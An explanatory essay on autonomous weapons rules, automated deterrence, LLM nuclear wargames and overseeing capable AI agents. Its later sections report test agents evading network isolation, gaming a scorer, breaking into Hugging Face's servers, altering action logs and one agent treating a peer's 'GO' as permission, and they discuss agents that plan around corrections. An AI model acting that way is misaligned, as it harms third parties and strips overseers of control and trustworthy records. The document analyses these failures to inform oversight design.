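The December 2025 draft by the United Nations expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, recommends that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes, including through changes it learns in real time. It also recommends that states review further development or modification of an existing weapon if this significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This second recommendation covers updates that people send out.

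In August 2026, the ICRC urged states to keep the detail in the draft's measures on human control, including the one on mission parameters. On the last day of the session, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it reads that measure as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Under that reading, a drone could learn where to take cover.

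Learning about targets is harder to classify. A commander might authorise a munition to attack rocket launchers, and after a month of learning it might count some lorries it would earlier have ignored as launchers. The written parameter is still "rocket launchers", but the munition now attacks different things, so a rule that protects only the written parameter would not cover the change. A state that takes the rule seriously would have to freeze the target-recognition software or have a person approve each change to it.

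States also disagreed about how large a change has to be for a measure to apply. In January 2026, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the Geneva talks, recorded concern about the word "significantly" in the measure on mission parameters. At the September session, delegates discussed whether the review of modified weapons should depend on a "substantial" impact, and Mexico, Belgium and others had concerns about that word. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate proposed "material", which she said was more familiar in legal review, and Mozambique also thought it clearer.

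"Substantial" suggests size, while lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. "Material" seems the better fit for software, because developers can rewrite most of a drone's navigation without affecting what it attacks, while a little extra training can change which lorries it mistakes for launchers. With a learned policy, nobody can tell from the size of a change what its effect will be, so the owner has to test the new model to find out whether it needs a review. Neither word specifies who decides whether a change qualifies.

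According to another United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate called the paragraph on modified weapons superfluous, saying that the concept of a legal review already covers modifications. Pakistan replied that such reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to want quick updates, defended the paragraph as an important safeguard against misuse and was willing to reword it. Russia's argument works if states treat a modified weapon as a new one. An officer who sends out a routine update every two weeks is unlikely to think of it that way, which is a good reason to state explicitly that reviews cover modifications.

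Small changes can also add up. If each update makes a munition 10% more likely to strike the wrong object, reviewers might reasonably call each one immaterial. But after twelve updates, the munition would strike the wrong object about three times as often. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one they fully approved, rather than with the previous version.

An owner can shorten most reviews by building the weapon in separate parts. If one model chooses the route, another recognises targets, and a fixed monitor enforces the limits on area and time, the owner could replace the route model after a few days of testing without changing the other parts. This would help a lot against an enemy who has learned the drone's routes, but not against one who has learned what the recognition software mistakes for a launcher, because fixing that needs a full review.

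### What frequent updates cost the owner

Each update can introduce new faults. Suppose each has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that testers miss. With 12 updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 22%. With 26 it is about 41%, and hurried testing would raise the 2% as well. Updating more often to stay ahead of the enemy therefore increases the risk of accidentally hurting the wrong people. Sending each new model to a few drones first would catch some faults, but the enemy would see the new model early.

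Each update also makes some of what a crew has learned from past launches out of date, such as when the munition will turn back or hesitate. If a crew needs a week to get used to a new model and models change every two weeks, the crew spends half its time with a weapon it doesn't know well. Reaching Critical Will reported that a few participants in the January consultations asked for the text to say that modifications to AI systems must lead to new training and technical support.

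Armies at war will find it hard to retrain every crew every two weeks. They can reduce the need for retraining by keeping the operating envelope the same in each new model and giving crews a page or so on what has changed. Crews will then still know what the munition may strike, and for how long, even if it flies differently after an update.

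## Automated responses that deter because they are predictable

An army that updates its drones every two weeks wants to stop the enemy from predicting them. A defender trying to deter an attack may instead want the enemy to be confident that an attack will bring a response. An automatic response is a threat, whereas published patrol odds only give the enemy information.

### The argument for removing the choice

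Suppose a state protects an ally's island with a ring of armed, unmanned boats, and a larger neighbour wants the island. To deter an attack, the defender must persuade the neighbour that the losses and risks would outweigh the gains, so the neighbour must expect a response. The neighbour knows about the boats but may doubt that the defender would use them, because a response could start a war that does the defender more harm than losing the island would. Charles de Gaulle raised the same doubt about American promises when he asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

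An automatic response is supposed to remove this doubt. If the boats' software fires at any warship that comes within 20 kilometres, the defender has no decision to make at the moment her nerve might fail. To be deterred, the neighbour still has to know about the rule and believe that the software works and that nobody will switch it off. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a state that can install the software can usually disable it.

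The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up a choice can be an advantage. In a game of chicken, two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must, unless he has thrown his own wheel away too. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to nuclear threats, arguing that a computer won't take the consequences of a launch into account unless someone programs it to. Machines also suit deterrence because it requires patience. Lecture notes on *credible commitments* from the University of California, San Diego, compare a deterrent threat to a tripwire, which one side sets up once and then waits, with no time limit, for its opponent to move.

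Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, considers a naval blockade much like the ring of boats. If the boats reliably fire when the neighbour crosses the line, and he knows they will, Sacks calls the result tripwire deterrence and considers it the most stable case. If the boats are unreliable but the neighbour believes the threat, the defender is bluffing and is safe only until he finds out. If they are reliable but he doesn't know it, he may attack by mistake. If they are unreliable and he has no clear idea what they will do, neither side can predict what will happen at the line.

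Sacks therefore recommends testing such systems openly, so that an adversary can see that they work. He acknowledges that open tests also help the adversary study the system, but he thinks openness serves deterrence better. His framework is theoretical, and he doesn't test it against past crises.

### How likely a response has to be

Suppose the neighbour gains 5 if he takes the island and nobody responds, loses 20 if the defender responds, and gets nothing if he stays at home. If he thinks the chance of a response is *p*, he expects an attack to bring him

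5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5 − 25*p*

This is negative once *p* exceeds 20%. In general, an attacker who gains *G* if unanswered and loses *L* if answered will hold back once the chance of a response exceeds *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Neighbour's situation | Chance of a response needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| Gains 5 or loses 20 | 20% |
| Gains 5 or loses 40 | 11% |
| Gains 15 or loses 20 | 43% |
| Gains 5 or loses 20, but loses 5 by doing nothing | 40% |
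| Gains 5 or loses 20, but loses 10 by doing nothing | 60% |

A response doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. In the first case, automating the boats adds nothing if the neighbour already sees a 40% chance that a human commander would order them to fire, but it could prevent the attack if he sees a 10% chance. The defender seldom knows which is true, because *p* is the neighbour's own estimate. She may also misjudge what he stands to lose by waiting. The last two rows describe an opponent who expects his position to worsen if he waits, which makes him much harder to deter.

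### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic nuclear response. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was semi-automatic. Once officers switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

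*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz wrote with Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, says more cautiously that the Soviet Union "may have built" the system. Former Soviet officers said in interviews that commanders were meant to activate it in a crisis to guarantee retaliation after a successful American first strike. Other former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated and perhaps developed such a system but never put it into service.

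Perimeter is a poor example of deterrence through predictability because Moscow did not announce it during the Cold War. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* mocks the same mistake, as its Soviet government switches on a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it. A secret system could still have been useful to Soviet leaders because, if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch at the first warning.

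A few American writers want a similar system. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave so little time to react that the United States may need an automated response. Most scholars want people to keep control of nuclear launches. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command.

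### Whether people believe automated threats more

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the steering-wheel argument in three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read his explicit threat of a nuclear response, which Russian officers would carry out in some versions and an AI system would launch automatically in others.

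| Participants | Effect of automating the explicit threat |
|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Estimated chance of a launch 12 points higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% for the non-automated threat |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Threat again more credible; no significant effect on willingness to cross the line |
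| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | Estimated chance of a launch about the same (39.1% and 38.5%); support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |

The first survey told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys left this out, which made them a harder test. The MPs' answers are the most interesting because MPs are the closest to real decision-makers. They thought a launch was barely more likely with automation, but they were less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that voters would be more likely to forgive them for backing down.

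These results give some support to the argument, but the surveys left out its hardest step. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to judge whether the system existed, worked and would stay on, while its opponent tried to mislead it about all three.

### Probing, provocation and false alarms

An opponent who knows the trigger can act safely just short of it, much as he can shelter within a known margin around a hospital. The neighbour can keep his warships 21 kilometres from the island and send fishing boats closer, then survey ships, then a floating platform. If he can get his gain of 5 in ten steps worth 0.5 each, and none of them triggers the response, the certainty of that response does not deter him.

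An unpredictable human commander might do better here. A step that gains only 0.5 isn't worth taking if the chance of losing 20 instead is above 0.5 ÷ 20.5, or about 2.4%. The neighbour might well think that annoying her carries that much risk. But firing on a survey ship would usually be unlawful, so the defender would do better to answer small steps with small measures, such as shadowing or jamming.

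A third party can also trigger the response. A militia that wants the two states at war could steal a warship and sail it across the line, or feed the boats false radar data that shows one crossing. The more dependable the response is, the more likely this plan is to work. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the same danger with automated nuclear systems, which hackers could manipulate to start a war between their enemies. An opponent might instead use hacking to disable the response before attacking.

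The boats would also respond to a false alarm as surely as to an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile strike with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert to be a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command, but a system set to respond automatically would have acted on it.

Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years on average. Over 30 years, a system that responds automatically has about a 95% chance of responding to at least one. If an officer catches nine false alarms in ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Better sensors would help in both cases, and some scholars expect AI to make early warning more accurate. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, and people who trust a machine too much may no longer question it as Petrov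 did.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling described a middle position between a certain response and one that depends entirely on a leader's nerve. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) has a chapter on randomised threats and another on "the threat that leaves something to chance".

Chance hides the next move in patrols, as it does in the games of pure conflict that Schelling (1959) discussed in *Randomization of threats and promises*. In a threat, chance makes an enormous punishment smaller by making it uncertain. An article on History News Network gives the example of two people on a cliff, one of whom will win a prize if the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can start dancing closer and closer to the edge. The other may doubt that he would jump on purpose and still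 believe that the risk of an accident is growing.

A programmer could build chance into the boats in two ways. The simpler is to have them respond to each crossing with a 30% probability. This is above the 20% threshold, so it deters the neighbour in the first example, provided he believes the odds. It also cuts the risk of answering at least one false alarm over 30 years from 95% to about 59%. But if the island is worth 10 to the neighbour rather than 5, the threshold rises to 33%, so he attacks, with a 70% chance of taking the island without a response.

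The second design is closer to the dance on the cliff. Each day the neighbour's fleet stays near the island, the boats have a 2% chance of opening fire. The cumulative risk reaches 18% after 10 days and 45% after 30, so both sides have a growing reason to settle. The neighbour can end the risk by leaving.

In Schelling's threat, the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control because crises are confusing and people make mistakes. In the second design, the defender must choose whether she can switch the daily draw off. If she can, the neighbour can wait for her to do so. If she can't, the boats may open fire an hour after the two sides have reached a deal. The boats would also fire on ships that have not attacked anyone, and an investigator would find that someone had written the 2% into the software on purpose. Limiting the draw to ships that have attacked would remove most of the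 legal difficulty, but also the growing pressure to settle.

Schelling was concerned with accidental war as well as the uses of risk. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists.

### Wargames with machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first wargames about autonomous systems and escalation. Players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal their resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away his steering wheel. But the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

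They also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that an attacker who kills soldiers can expect their government to respond, which is why the United States sent a brigade to West Berlin in 1961. The neighbour in the island example might reasonably think that nobody would go to war over a sunken robot boat. The study was exploratory and drew on a single wargame, so it identified possible problems but did not show how often they would occur.

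More recently, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model playing the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

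Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme step short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline, often by suddenly using or threatening nuclear weapons. This fits the last rows of the threshold table, since a player who will lose by waiting is harder to deter.

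Payne also concluded that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other's threats as just as credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome seems to have depended on what each side believed the other would do, although each pairing played only one such game.

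The rules of Payne's game help explain the results, because the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a different game in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two states avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference.

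None of these experiments tested an automatic response, since the models were playing leaders with a choice. They are still a reason not to put a language model in charge of a tripwire, since a defender automates the response to make it predictable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis and escalated in no predictable pattern.

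### Announcing the response but not the details

A defender can tell a neighbour that a response will come without revealing its exact trigger, timing or form. This provides much of the deterrent effect of an automatic response while keeping people in control of it. The enemy can foresee the result but not the moves, as with a missile that weaves on its way to a known target. Sacks similarly argues that unpredictability is most useful at the level of whole operations. For example, a state can show one new weapon in an exercise and leave its opponent to wonder what else it has.

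| What the defender keeps back | What she gains | How it can fail in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | The neighbour can't work safely just below it | He may cross it without meaning to |
| The timing | Officers have time to check for a false alarm | He may take the delay for weakness and go further |
| The means | He can't prepare a defence against it | He may mistake a limited response for the start of a larger attack |

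Keeping the trigger secret is the riskiest of the three. Deterrence also depends on the neighbour believing that he will be safe if he holds back, and in a crisis he may doubt it. Suppose he thinks there is a chance *q* that the defender will strike even if he does nothing. He then loses 20*q* on average by holding back, so he does so only if the chance of a response to an attack exceeds 20% + 0.8*q*. If *q* is 30%, the threshold rises from 20% to 44%. If he thinks she is just as likely to strike whether he attacks or not, no threat will deter him.

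The defender can lower *q* by telling the neighbour what is safe. She might promise that her boats will never fire on ships more than 50 kilometres from the island, but keep secret where within that distance they will. The neighbour then knows how to stay safe, but not how close he can come before the boats fire. This works only if he receives the promise and believes it. If both sides' forces respond automatically, they may exchange more shots before either government can explain that the first was an accident.

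## Overseeing AI agents more capable than their supervisors

The boats around the island follow a rule short enough for their owner to know exactly when they will fire. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that has no such rule. It takes a goal in ordinary words, plans its own steps and carries them out with the tools it has. If the agent is better at the task than its supervisor, she can't expect to foresee those steps, even if nobody is trying to hide them.

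### Why skill makes moves harder to predict

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Spectators who play worse than the computer therefore cannot predict all of its moves.

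Supervisors who can't predict a more capable agent's actions can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, imagines guessing the next chess move of Kasparov and then of a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would make the same guess for both, so knowing that Kasparov is stronger helps him guess who will win but not the next move. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

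A famous example is the March 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. For its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's team said the program had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would choose that move. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

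In the fourth game of Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo, Lee played a surprising move, AlphaGo followed with several bad ones, and Lee won. Spectators who had just learned to respect AlphaGo's strange moves couldn't tell at first whether these were brilliant too. When a strong player does something odd, a weaker observer often can't tell whether the player has seen further or made a mistake.

### Judging an agent by its results

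An overseer might conclude that she only needs to foresee the outcome of an agent's actions, not each step. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that someone has to approve a more capable agent without knowing its exact future actions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, consider people in control if they can set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This definition fits the overseer's view because it doesn't always require people to direct the AI system itself. Generals already work this way, since they don't know every order their officers give.

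The weak premise is that the overseer knows the agent's aim and limits. People could predict that AlphaGo would win because they knew it was playing to win and could do nothing except place stones. Yudkowsky similarly notes that a chess novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent that can run commands on a computer has far more ways to reach its goal, and some of them affect other people.

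Chin and colleagues require that the goals of a system's parts fit the goals of the whole, and that people have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A run of good results doesn't prove that either condition holds.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

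METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some tasks were impossible because they specified a flaw that nobody could exploit. METR, which evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Agents in training had already found ways around both restrictions in May and June, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The people who led the repair didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

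About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Within hours they had a general way to produce the flags, which would have been enough to pass because OpenAI's scoring software checked only the flags. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had not installed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ruined their own attempts to gather information for the group.

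The agents then looked for clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part in breaking into its servers on 11 July. They obtained a limited amount of private data, but their scores did not improve.

Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. But of the 533 agents that METR counted as having been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

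Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

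### What the overseers could have foreseen

An overseer who relied on outcomes would have correctly predicted that the agents would collect flags wherever they could, but that prediction would not have warned her about Hugging Face. She might have assumed that the agents were trying to solve the tasks, when many were trying to get a passing score. Even if she had known their aim, she would also have needed to know about their mistaken belief about the scorer. Observers could predict AlphaGo's result from its aim because AlphaGo had the correct rules of Go.

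The agents' aim was hard to establish even afterwards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, though it called those agents often unreliable. Its account of what the agents under investigation did is therefore firmer than its account of why they did it. Ajeya Cotra, a member of the team, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

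The case was extreme in some respects. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and most never joined the message board. It later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tasks more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring, which had not covered these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own results, and it had improved the monitor with hindsight from the investigation.

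An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI found that agents running another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public data set on Hugging Face.

### Consistent and erratic failures

How much an overseer can learn from one failure depends on whether the agent would fail the same way again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

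error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats, as when the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

Researchers tested models released by 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. One possible explanation is that a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible, in which case the pattern is partly due to the questions. Size had a mixed effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy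 questions and more erratic ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

The idea that more intelligent systems behave less consistently goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also worked on the 2026 paper. A critic replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's "incoherence" measure describes the mix of a model's errors, not how many it makes. Suppose a weak model has an error of 0.10, of which 20% is variance, and a strong one has an error of 0.02, of which 80% is variance. The strong model is four times as "incoherent", but it has less variance (0.016 against 0.02) and less repeated error (0.004 against 0.08).

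A member of the paper's team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for advanced AI. Sohl-Dickstein still thought it much better to have a model whose errors are mostly variance, because such a model is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The Hugging Face agents pursued a passing score for days, which looks like consistent failure. However, the 700 agents were reading the same messages, so they were not 700 independent trials. Hägele and colleagues had also warned that consistent errors could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, though they believed their own tasks rewarded what they intended. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some kinds of cheating in its main model.

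| | What it means for an overseer | What it means for an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent failure | She can reproduce it in one replay and fix it, but other copies of the agent won't catch it | A trick that works once will work again, on every copy |
| Erratic failure | She needs many trials to find it, but other copies can outvote the one that errs | A trick works only some of the time, so it pays mainly when trying is cheap |

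If three copies of an agent each err 10% of the time, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when they all err in the same situations. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging several answers reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. They also noted that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions, because an agent can't undo them and try again. A commander can have three copies vote on whether a lorry is a launcher, but the vote has to happen before any of them fires.

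### A weaker system or a stronger one

Sahoo (2026) writes in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing such agents, that armed forces are starting to use them. An agent that takes orders in ordinary language can misinterpret them, unlike a drone that follows fixed waypoints. Sahoo also warns that an agent may accept a correction and then plan around it, so that its behaviour hardly changes, or take many small steps that together can't be undone.

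A commander may therefore have to choose between a stronger system and a weaker one whose behaviour she can anticipate. Suppose the weaker munition mistakes five lorries in 100 for launchers, and nine in ten of those mistakes involve lorries carrying long pipes. The stronger one mistakes only one in 100, but nobody has found a pattern in its mistakes.

If the commander can keep the weaker munition away from building sites, its error rate falls to about one in 200, half that of the stronger one. She can also explain beforehand where it is dangerous, which helps her make the judgments that weapons law requires before an attack, and her crews will know when to distrust it. In a town full of building sites, however, she can't avoid the pipes, and the stronger munition would endanger fewer people.

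Once the enemy learns about the pipes, he can also use them as bait for the weaker munition. He would find it harder to plan against the stronger one, which may also do better against his advanced weapons, so a commander who refuses it could lose soldiers she might have saved. But the stronger munition may have a hidden weakness that the enemy finds first, as happened with KataGo.

An error rate of one in 100 also does not measure how bad the worst error could be. If the stronger munition carries a small warhead and can fly only over an empty valley, the commander can accept not knowing which lorry it will misidentify. For an agent that can choose targets across a whole region, a low average error rate is not enough, and the weaker system is the better choice until someone can enforce tighter limits on the stronger one.

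Wood and Rebera defend some use of systems that nobody fully understands, provided that the users have good judgment and know enough about what the system does. In their example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, nobody may be in a position to notice the mistake in time. So the defence is strongest where a person must act on the system's output before it can cause harm.

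### Narrowing the gap

Limits on an agent's authority fill part of the gap in the outcomes argument. They must hold even if the agent tries hard to get past them, so engineers should build them outside the agent, like the software monitors that enforce a drone's envelope. Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it would be to undo, and the agent must ask for new authority once the total reaches the commander's limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but only 25 between them, so they can't all use their full allowance.

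Somebody has to score the actions beforehand, which is difficult if the danger comes from actions nobody thought of. The commander could give any unlisted action the maximum score, so a drone with a budget of 5 would have to stop and ask after five of them.

A supervisor can also delegate in stages, starting with tasks that people can check and extending the agent's authority as its record grows. A record on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An agent should therefore have less freedom on harder or longer tasks, however well it has done before. Sahoo's drones must confirm their status with their operators every 15 minutes, and a drone that misses a check may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

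In a scenario Sahoo invented to show how the measures fit together, an enemy feeds false data to the drones. One drone acknowledges the commander's correction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. The system then restricts all the drones, and the commander resets what that drone had concluded from the false data. Because the scenario is invented, it is not evidence that the measures would work.

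An agent's explanations can give its overseer warning before it acts. Several Hugging Face agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their scope, and OpenAI's monitors now look for such remarks. But METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people, and about 7% of the records contained small alterations. An army should keep its records where its agents can't change them, and it needs people with time to read them. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason to save a commander's attention for actions she can't undo.

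Stop conditions tell an agent when to give up. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks, and the company now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Its staff must also stop the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A commander could set similar conditions for a drone, such as a missed check-in, a used-up budget or an order from a source it can't verify. The condition on unverified orders would have stopped the agent that took "GO" for permission, and it would also protect a drone against orders forged by an enemy.

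An enemy who learns the stop conditions can trigger them. If drones halt whenever they lose contact, he can jam their radios just before his convoy crosses a bridge. If they continue without contact, nobody can call off an attack that has gone wrong. The commander can instead let jammed drones keep watching the bridge but not fire. The convoy would still get across, but she would know where it went.
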